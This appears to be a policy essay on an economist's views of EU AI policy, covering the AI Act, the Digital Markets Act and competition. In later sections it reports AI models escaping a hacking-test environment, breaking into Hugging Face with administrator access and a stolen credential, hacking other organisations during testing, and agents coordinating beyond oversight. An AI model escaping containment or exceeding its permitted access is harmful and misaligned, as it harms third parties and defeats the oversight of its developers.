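Martens had already advised the EU not to try to match the US in building the most advanced models. According to Bruegel's *Catch-up with the US or prosper below the tech frontier?* (2024), investors put more than $35 billion into AI start-ups worldwide in the first half of 2024, and 6 percent of that went to the EU. The Commission wanted to help AI companies by opening the EU's network of nine scientific supercomputers to them. Martens objected that these machines had a few thousand AI chips each at most, while Meta's most advanced centre reportedly had 600,000. He put the cost of chips for nine such centres at $162 billion a year. That is a rather unfair comparison, as Europe would hardly need nine copies of Meta's largest centre, but the chips for just one would cost $18 billion, more than twice the network's entire budget for 2021 to 2027.

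He also thought more hardware wouldn't solve the main problem. A start-up with a trained model needs investors, cloud computing to run the model, and an established business to sell it through. Europe is short of all three, so many of its researchers and patents end up in the US. Public money can replace private investment, but it can't supply millions of existing customers. The Commission's plan also left open who would get computing time, what they would pay, and whether a start-up could keep using the machines to answer customers' questions after training its model.

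He made the same complaint about the September 2024 report on EU competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank. In *Draghi disappoints on digital* (Bruegel, 2024), Martens accepts Draghi's diagnosis that Europe lags in productivity because it has fallen behind in digital technology, but he thinks the remedies focus too much on telecoms, chips and data centres. Draghi blamed expensive electricity and property for the weakness of European cloud companies, yet American firms pay the same prices when they build in Europe. Their advantage is that they sell software and business services along with the computing, as Draghi concedes later in the report. Merging small European providers would not give them those services. Martens would rather see European firms copy Snowflake and Palantir, American companies that built data businesses on other firms' clouds without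 public money.

Martens suggests that Europe could instead prosper below the frontier, with small, specialised models that companies adapt from existing ones using their own data. He argues that most of the productivity gains from AI should come from such uses, which need far less computing. Silicon Continent's *The smart second mover* similarly recommends that Europe become a fast and sophisticated user of AI, because the makers of models may capture little of the value if prices keep falling. Csernatoni (2025), however, argues that Europe needs more investment and its own digital infrastructure to secure its technological sovereignty.

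By Martens's rough break-even calculation, even the combined market of the advanced economies is barely large enough to pay for frontier AI, so a separate European effort would need a permanent subsidy. He calls this the price of geopolitical independence but does not say whether Europe should pay it. In 2024 he took some comfort from the many open-weight models, which anyone can download and a supplier cannot easily withdraw. As of late 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. That makes his strategy more practical, because European firms can build on models nearly as good as the best. But Europe now also has to decide whether it can trust China, and Martens considered only whether it could trust the US.

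The strategy would probably help Europe use AI better, but it may not earn European AI companies much profit. Martens describes the market for adapted models as very competitive, with more than a dozen new ones released every hour. Small firms could find it as hard as large ones to charge more than their running costs.

### AI answers and Google's grip on search

Google's position in search rests on a network effect, since users' clicks improve its results and better results attract more users. Martens argues in *The challenge of AI encroachment into online search and advertising* (2025) that AI models have no such effect by themselves, although companies could create one by collecting data from their users. AI answers also save people from opening several pages. That gives Google real competition, but it draws attention away from the original pages and from the advertising that pays for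 them. In *What should be done about Google's quasi-monopoly in search?* (2023), Martens had already weighed competition from AI against mandatory data sharing. By December 2025, he thought regulators might need to rethink their approach to Google.

AI answers are clearly hurting websites, but there is less sign that Google is losing ground. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) reports that people increasingly read the AI answer and stop clicking, and that Google has admitted the open web is in rapid decline, though Google was referring to display advertising. The business school IMD described the company's dominance as "largely intact". Google's AI summaries, which appear above the search results, had more than two billion monthly users by mid-2025, according to Communications of the ACM's *Answer Engines Redefine Search*. Wolters Kluwer's *AI Overviews Are Harming Competition,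 Letting Publishers Opt-out Won’t Help* describes these summaries as Google's response to ChatGPT and as harmful to competition.

Advertising is moving into AI answers. In January 2026, OpenAI decided to carry advertisements in ChatGPT (Goutbeek 2026, *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*). A few months later, Google announced a redesigned search with advertisements inside its AI answers. Some of these may include a chat agent, so users never have to visit a website. *Google’s AI Shift Is Causing a Collective Freak-Out* (Olson 2026) describes advertisers' alarm. AI may therefore reduce publishers' revenue without reducing Google's by much.

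### Can the Digital Markets Act keep AI open?

The DMA does not list AI models among the services it covers, but it does cover the operating systems and search engines that contain them. In 2024 Martens asked whether this meant that Apple, Google and Microsoft would have to let users replace the built-in AI model with another, and that Google would have to share the questions people put to its AI. He thought separating the models from the services around them would be complicated and costly, and might do consumers more harm than good.

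The DeepSeek brief added a financial objection. If competition pushes the price of AI down to the cost of running it, a large firm can recover its training costs by bundling the model with something more profitable, such as office software. Article 6(7) of the DMA obliges gatekeepers to give other companies the same access to their operating systems as their own services get. Martens feared that this would undo the bundling and, with it, the business case for the large models that small models depend on.

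Fiona Scott Morton, another senior fellow at Bruegel, is much more enthusiastic about the same article. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must apply it to AI on Android phones, and in April it published draft measures. Users can already install a competing assistant, but it can't do most of what makes an assistant useful. Scott Morton (2026), in *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, explains what Google currently keeps for Gemini, its own assistant. Holding down the home button opens Google's tools and gives them access to what is on the screen. Other companies' wake words cannot use the dedicated, always-on chip that detects "Hey Google". Only one assistant at a time can search the data that a user's apps store on the phone. Gemini can also carry out tasks inside other apps, and Google's small on-device model serves only Google's own services.

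The draft would give competitors free access to all of this, with the user's consent and on terms as good as Gemini's, mostly by 1 January 2027. The Commission was due to decide finally by 27 July 2026.

Scott Morton bases her case on what happened in search. Google paid Apple about 36 percent of the resulting search revenue to be the default search engine on Apple devices, and required Android phone makers to install Google Search. Competitors never got enough queries to improve, and a decade of antitrust cases failed to repair the damage. She thinks AI could go the same way, because a firm with most of the users can learn from their conversations. Martens also treats this as a risk, but one that has not yet materialised. If conversations improve models as much as clicks improve search, waiting for the risk to materialise would be a mistake.

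His worry about bundling is less persuasive for Android. The draft would let Google keep Gemini on the phone and earn money from it, and would only stop it from withholding features that other assistants need. Google also has a very large advertising business to pay for its models.

Scott Morton is less convincing when she predicts that the rules will draw AI entrepreneurs to Europe. She cites the Draghi report, which found that US companies receive 61 percent of global funding for AI start-ups, Chinese companies 17 percent and European companies 6 percent. She suggests that guaranteed access to European phones could help close the gap, but a company in California would get the same access as one in Paris. The rules may also leave European consumers worse off, at least for a while. Apple has delayed its new AI version of Siri in the EU and blames the DMA.

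ICLE, a law and economics research centre, opposes extending the DMA to AI because AI is too varied to count as one service and start-ups, not incumbents, took the early lead. This is a good reason not to add "AI" to the DMA's list, but it does not affect the Android case, which relies on rules for operating systems. ICLE's security warning does apply to that case, because deep access for one outside company can mean deep access for many, and an assistant that reads messages and operates apps is an obvious target for attackers. EPICENTER, a network of free-market think tanks that also opposes the extension, accuses the EU in *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026) of regulating AI "into insecurity". Scott Morton replies that Google could set eligibility criteria for the companies that get access. Much would depend on how strict Google could make them, since strict criteria could also keep competitors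 out.

The think tank ITIF objects to a parallel case on search data, in which the Commission treats chatbots as part of the search market. ITIF questions what market failure remains to be corrected if chatbots compete so closely with Google. Martens's work on search lends some support to this objection, but his argument for making all search engines pool their data applies even where competition is healthy. Wolters Kluwer's *Rolling with the Punches* notes that a US federal judge ordered a similar remedy in September 2025, requiring Google to share search data with competitors. Three months later, Martens saw no tangible results from such remedies.

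The effect of these rules also depends on whether the Commission enforces them. In its April 2026 review, the Commission found the DMA "fit for purpose". By then it had issued two fines, of €500 million to Apple and €200 million to Meta, both in April 2025. Küsters, in *Making Enforcement Negotiable?*, calculates that formal decisions fell from 1.34 a month to 0.85 after Donald Trump returned to the US presidency in January 2025. He also cites reports that the Commission prepared a large fine against Google but held it back under American pressure. He accepts that the slowdown could have other causes, such as a staff shortage or the natural course of a new law.

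## Does Martens think the AI Act helps or harms?

Martens was undecided about the AI Act in early 2024, when the EU was about to adopt it. By the end of 2025 he thought it was discouraging investment and wanted the EU to give developers far more freedom to experiment.

The Act sorts uses of AI by risk and leaves most of them alone. It bans a few, such as social scoring (rating people by their behaviour or character), and requires chatbots to tell people they are talking to a machine. Most of the rules concern high-risk uses in areas such as hiring, education and public services. According to Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, the maker of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, check its data, keep logs, inform users, make sure a person can oversee it, and put it through a formal assessment.

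The Act sets separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Developers must document their models and comply with EU copyright law. If training a model took more than 10^25 computing operations, the Act presumes that it poses a systemic risk, meaning that it could do harm on a large scale. Its developer must then test it for dangerous behaviour, report serious incidents and protect it against hackers.

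### Why did Martens leave the verdict open in 2024?

The Act is essentially a product-safety law, and in Bruegel's *The European Union AI Act*, published in March 2024, Martens doubts that this approach suits general-purpose models. An inspector can test a program that screens job applications because its purpose is known, but nobody can list in advance all the uses of a chatbot, which can write a poem, a contract or a computer virus. To cover such unforeseen uses, the Act imposes a general duty to respect fundamental rights, but Martens does not think this settles much. For example, charging richer customers more can pay for discounts for poorer ones or simply exploit people, so a rule that always allows or always bans it will sometimes be wrong.

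This is a good argument against approving a chatbot the way a regulator approves a lift. It is weaker against the systemic-risk rules, because they require developers to test what a model can do, whatever customers want it for.

The Act also leaves unclear who is responsible for a model once other companies have built on it. Suppose a travel website adds an AI assistant that one firm built on another firm's model. Martens asks whether the website or the maker of the assistant is the "deployer", the Act's term for whoever puts a system to use. The Act left such questions to later guidelines. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), a policy brief on a study for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, lists unclear responsibilities and high compliance costs among the Act's main problems.

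Martens also objected to judging models one at a time. A chatbot can search for flights through a plugin or pass a calculation to another program, so the risk depends on the combination. He then asked how closely companies could integrate their products before they distorted the market, rather than pursuing the safety problem.

His last argument was that the cost of compliance weighs more heavily on small companies. If the paperwork cost €200,000, to take an invented figure, it would use up a fifth of the revenue of a start-up that earns €1 million, but only a tiny share of a large technology company's. Martens feared that European developers would stick to small models that escape the strictest rules but are far from the technological frontier. He gave no estimate of the actual costs. He also saw possible benefits, since other countries might copy the Act, which would even out the burden,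 and a European seal of confidence might help to sell a model.

Martens mistakenly wrote that no available model reached the threshold. His own footnote puts OpenAI's GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the threshold. (Meta's Llama 2, at 8 × 10^23, was at about a twelfth of it.) So the strictest duties were going to apply to at least one model already in use, not only to the next generation.

He had better grounds for doubting that computing power is a good measure of risk. Small models can be as versatile as large ones and make more mistakes. Distillation has since strengthened his point, because it can give a small model much of a powerful one's ability with very little computation. The Act lets the Commission classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but that helps only if the Commission identifies the model in time.

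Martens concluded that the Act might turn out to be a "precocious" instrument that encouraged trustworthy AI or a "premature" one that stifled innovation, depending on how the Commission filled in the details.

### Why did he turn against the guidelines?

In October 2024 Martens still hoped that "pro-innovation guidelines" would help, and he wanted the EU to shorten the period of uncertainty as much as possible. By December 2025, when he wrote about the omnibus proposals for Bruegel, he saw the guidelines themselves as the problem. The Act had already led to about two dozen guidelines and implementing acts, and the Commission was promising more.

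He gave three reasons. Guidelines take several years to write and approve, investors do not know the rules in the meantime, and he thought many guidelines would be out of date before they were approved. The industry working parties that draft them are not always representative. Once the guidelines exist, firms have to treat them as law, although EU legislators have no control over them.

A document on IPEX, an information exchange for the EU's parliaments, lists at least nine sets of guidelines in preparation. One of them covers responsibilities along the AI value chain, the question Martens had raised about the travel website.

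But the guidelines are a response to a vague law. Without them, firms would have to guess what the Act means until a court ruled, which could take even longer. Martens's complaint applies better to how legislators wrote the Act than to the Commission's attempts to explain it. He also offered no estimate of how much investment the Act had put off. His evidence on delay came from the GDPR, which had delayed several AI models in Europe.

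He concluded that "excessive precaution should be abandoned". He proposed replacing it with a much broader regulatory sandbox, in which firms try out new products under a regulator's supervision without immediately facing all the rules. The Commission's proposal already included an EU-level sandbox run by its AI Office. Martens wanted to open it to the development and deployment of AI models in general, and hoped it could become "the kernel of a single EU AI regime".

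A sandbox would let a start-up get an answer about its own product without waiting years for a guideline, and deal with one regulator instead of 27. The regulator would see new technology early. But supervision takes staff, so a sandbox can admit only a limited number of firms. If every developer may join and nobody has time to supervise them, the sandbox amounts to deregulation.

Martens also does not say who would pay if an experiment harmed someone outside it. In the national sandboxes the Act provides for, participants remain liable for damage to third parties, but authorities do not fine them if they follow the agreed plan in good faith. A broader sandbox would need at least these rules.

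### What did the AI omnibus change?

Martens expected the omnibus to take at least a year to get through the EU's institutions, but it took about eight months. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026, the Council adopted it on 29 June, and it entered into force on 27 July, according to Digital Policy Alert.

The main change is a delay to the high-risk rules. They will apply to stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, from 2 December 2027 and to AI inside products from 2 August 2028, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *The Liability Handover* (2026). That is a delay of 16 months for stand-alone systems and a year for products. The original proposal, published by the Council of the EU, linked the starting date to whether technical standards were ready. Fixed dates are easier to plan for, so the final law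 addresses a small part of Martens's complaint about uncertainty.

One set of duties moved forward, so since 2 August 2026 companies that put high-risk AI into certain regulated products have had to monitor it after sale and report serious incidents. Most of the rules meant to prevent such incidents apply two years later.

Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) is about as critical of the changes as Martens was. It calls them "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU gained time without reducing the excessive demands on high-risk systems.

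The omnibus did not postpone the rules for general-purpose models, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Before these powers took effect, Agence Europe reported a reply in which the commissioner Henna Virkkunen said developers would have to answer the Commission's requests for information and, where necessary, give it access to their models. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in the EU and fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

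In 2024 Martens predicted that the AI Office would be short of resources. Before August it had 140 staff, with 40 of them working on AI safety. That is a small team to examine the world's most advanced models, although Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that the EU was expanding the office.

### Does the market punish dangerous AI?

Martens's case for less precaution relies heavily on market discipline. He wrote in December 2025 that firms that release bad models "will be punished by the market, long before regulators can punish them". His one example is from February 2024, when Google stopped its Gemini model from generating images of people because the pictures were inaccurate. Google was embarrassed, and users could see the errors and switch to another product.

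None of that was true of the break-ins of July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when, between 9 and 13 July, they escaped from the test environment, reached the open internet and broke into part of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. The Dukakis Institute's *The Summer Of Rogue AI* says that the intruder obtained administrator access, reached stores of source code and used a stolen credential to connect outside systems to the company's network. According to Fortune, Anthropic said on 31 July that its own models had hacked into three other organisations during testing.

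Hugging Face was not a customer, so it could not take its business elsewhere. Suppose, again with invented figures, that better containment would cost a developer €2 million and prevent €10 million of damage, of which €9 million would fall on strangers and €1 million on the developer. The developer would save money by doing nothing. Competition does not correct this, and may make it worse, because careful firms have higher costs. Martens bases his argument for sharing data on benefits to people outside a deal, so it is odd that he leaves out harm to them when he argues against precaution.

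The models were also still in testing, so there were no sales to lose. OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have remained among the leading developers despite the incidents.

Martens could fairly reply that regulators did no better. The Commission's powers began about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale, though not tests in real-world conditions. It is unclear whether a laboratory test is still exempt once it has spread to another company's servers. If it is, the Act does not cover accidents like these, which is a large gap.

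### Does the Act cover AI agents?

In the same article, Martens used AI agents as evidence that the Act was already behind the technology. He defined them as systems that can set goals, plan and carry out long tasks with little human oversight, and wrote that they "are not covered".

Taken literally, this claim is wrong. The Act defines an AI system as one that operates with "varying levels of autonomy" and produces outputs, including decisions, that can affect physical or virtual environments, which describes an agent rather well. An agent that screens job applicants falls under the high-risk rules, and the model inside it falls under the rules for general-purpose models. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that the Act applies wherever people in the EU use a system's output, so a developer cannot avoid it by moving abroad.

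Martens has a better case if he meant that the Act contains no rules designed for agents. Writing and running code does not by itself make an agent high-risk under the Act, however much damage the agent could do. The oversight rules for high-risk systems also assume that a person can follow what a system is doing. Investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from the attack on Hugging Face, an average of one every 25 seconds over five days.

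Agents also support Martens's 2024 objection to judging models one at a time. *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI* (Fortunato, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents at OpenAI sent one another tens of thousands of messages through shared infrastructure, and that no single model explains what they did together. Fortunato compares the Act to banking regulation before the financial crisis, which examined individual banks and missed the danger in the system as a whole. Both arguments are reasons for more supervision, but by 2025 Martens was asking for less.

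### The case for stronger supervision

Customers and courts can do little after the fact about harm that is irreversible or too large for the responsible company to pay for. This is the best reason to make developers test and secure their most powerful models before release. Martens's worry about small firms matters little here, because the systemic-risk rules apply mainly to companies that can afford enormous training runs, and spending a few million more on safety tests would hardly put them out of business.

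His argument that nobody can foresee all the uses of a general-purpose model is a reason to keep monitoring it after release. Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026), in *When AI Agents Attack*, want the EU to monitor autonomous agents in real time. *The right balance*, a Bruegel paper from June 2026, proposes lighter rules before release in return for strong monitoring, judicial review and liability afterwards. This would keep much of the freedom Martens wants while making firms pay for the damage they cause, which market discipline does not do.

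EU law will make producers of software and AI strictly liable for defects in products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, so victims will not need to prove negligence. Courts will be able to order companies to disclose evidence, and in some cases they will be able to presume that a defect caused the harm. But this law compensates individuals, so it would not have helped Hugging Face. The Commission dropped a separate directive on AI liability in 2025. Fortunato adds that liability law depends on identifying one actor, one action and one harm, which may be impossible when thousands of interactions between agents contributed to the damage.

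Readers might take several Bruegel pieces from 2026 for Martens's work, including *The right balance*. Bruegel's *Microeconomic policies* page lists others on harm after deployment, why AI goes rogue and sharing information about AI failures, and another Bruegel piece, from September, calls the spread of AI models "essentially uncontrollable". The lists give no author for any of them. Several Bruegel researchers write about AI and the institute takes no position of its own, so these pieces don't show what Martens thinks.

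Bruegel's researchers disagree in their signed pieces. In March 2026 Mario Mariniello, another senior fellow, argued that deregulating AI would not boost European technology markets, according to Bruegel's *Commentary* page. Martens and the economist Alicia García-Herrero wrote an article, dated 19 October 2026, about China's plans to restrict foreign use of its AI models. Its summary on the same page suggests that Europe may need to do more to develop its own models. This differs considerably from Martens's 2024 advice to prosper below the frontier.

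### What has Martens said about catastrophic risk?

Martens has written very little about AI that helps somebody build a weapon or escapes human control. Bruegel's *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, a newsletter version of his 2024 analysis, calls general-purpose models "a source of concern", especially when they become very large and pose systemic risks. The analysis describes several ways around developers' guardrails, such as tampering with the training data or hiding malicious code in ready-made prompts. But neither it nor the December 2025 article discusses those two dangers, and no title on his Bruegel page in May 2026 was about such dangers.

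In a column on interest.co.nz, the economist Kenneth Rogoff compares the attack on Hugging Face to a laboratory leak caused by human error and hubris rather than malice. He thinks rogue states and terrorist groups will eventually try to use open models to develop biological weapons. Martens's strategy for Europe depends on open models. In 2024 he acknowledged that their guardrails are easier to get around, but he weighed this against the new applications and businesses that openness makes possible. He doesn't weigh those gains against harm on the scale Rogoff describes in either of his assessments of the Act.
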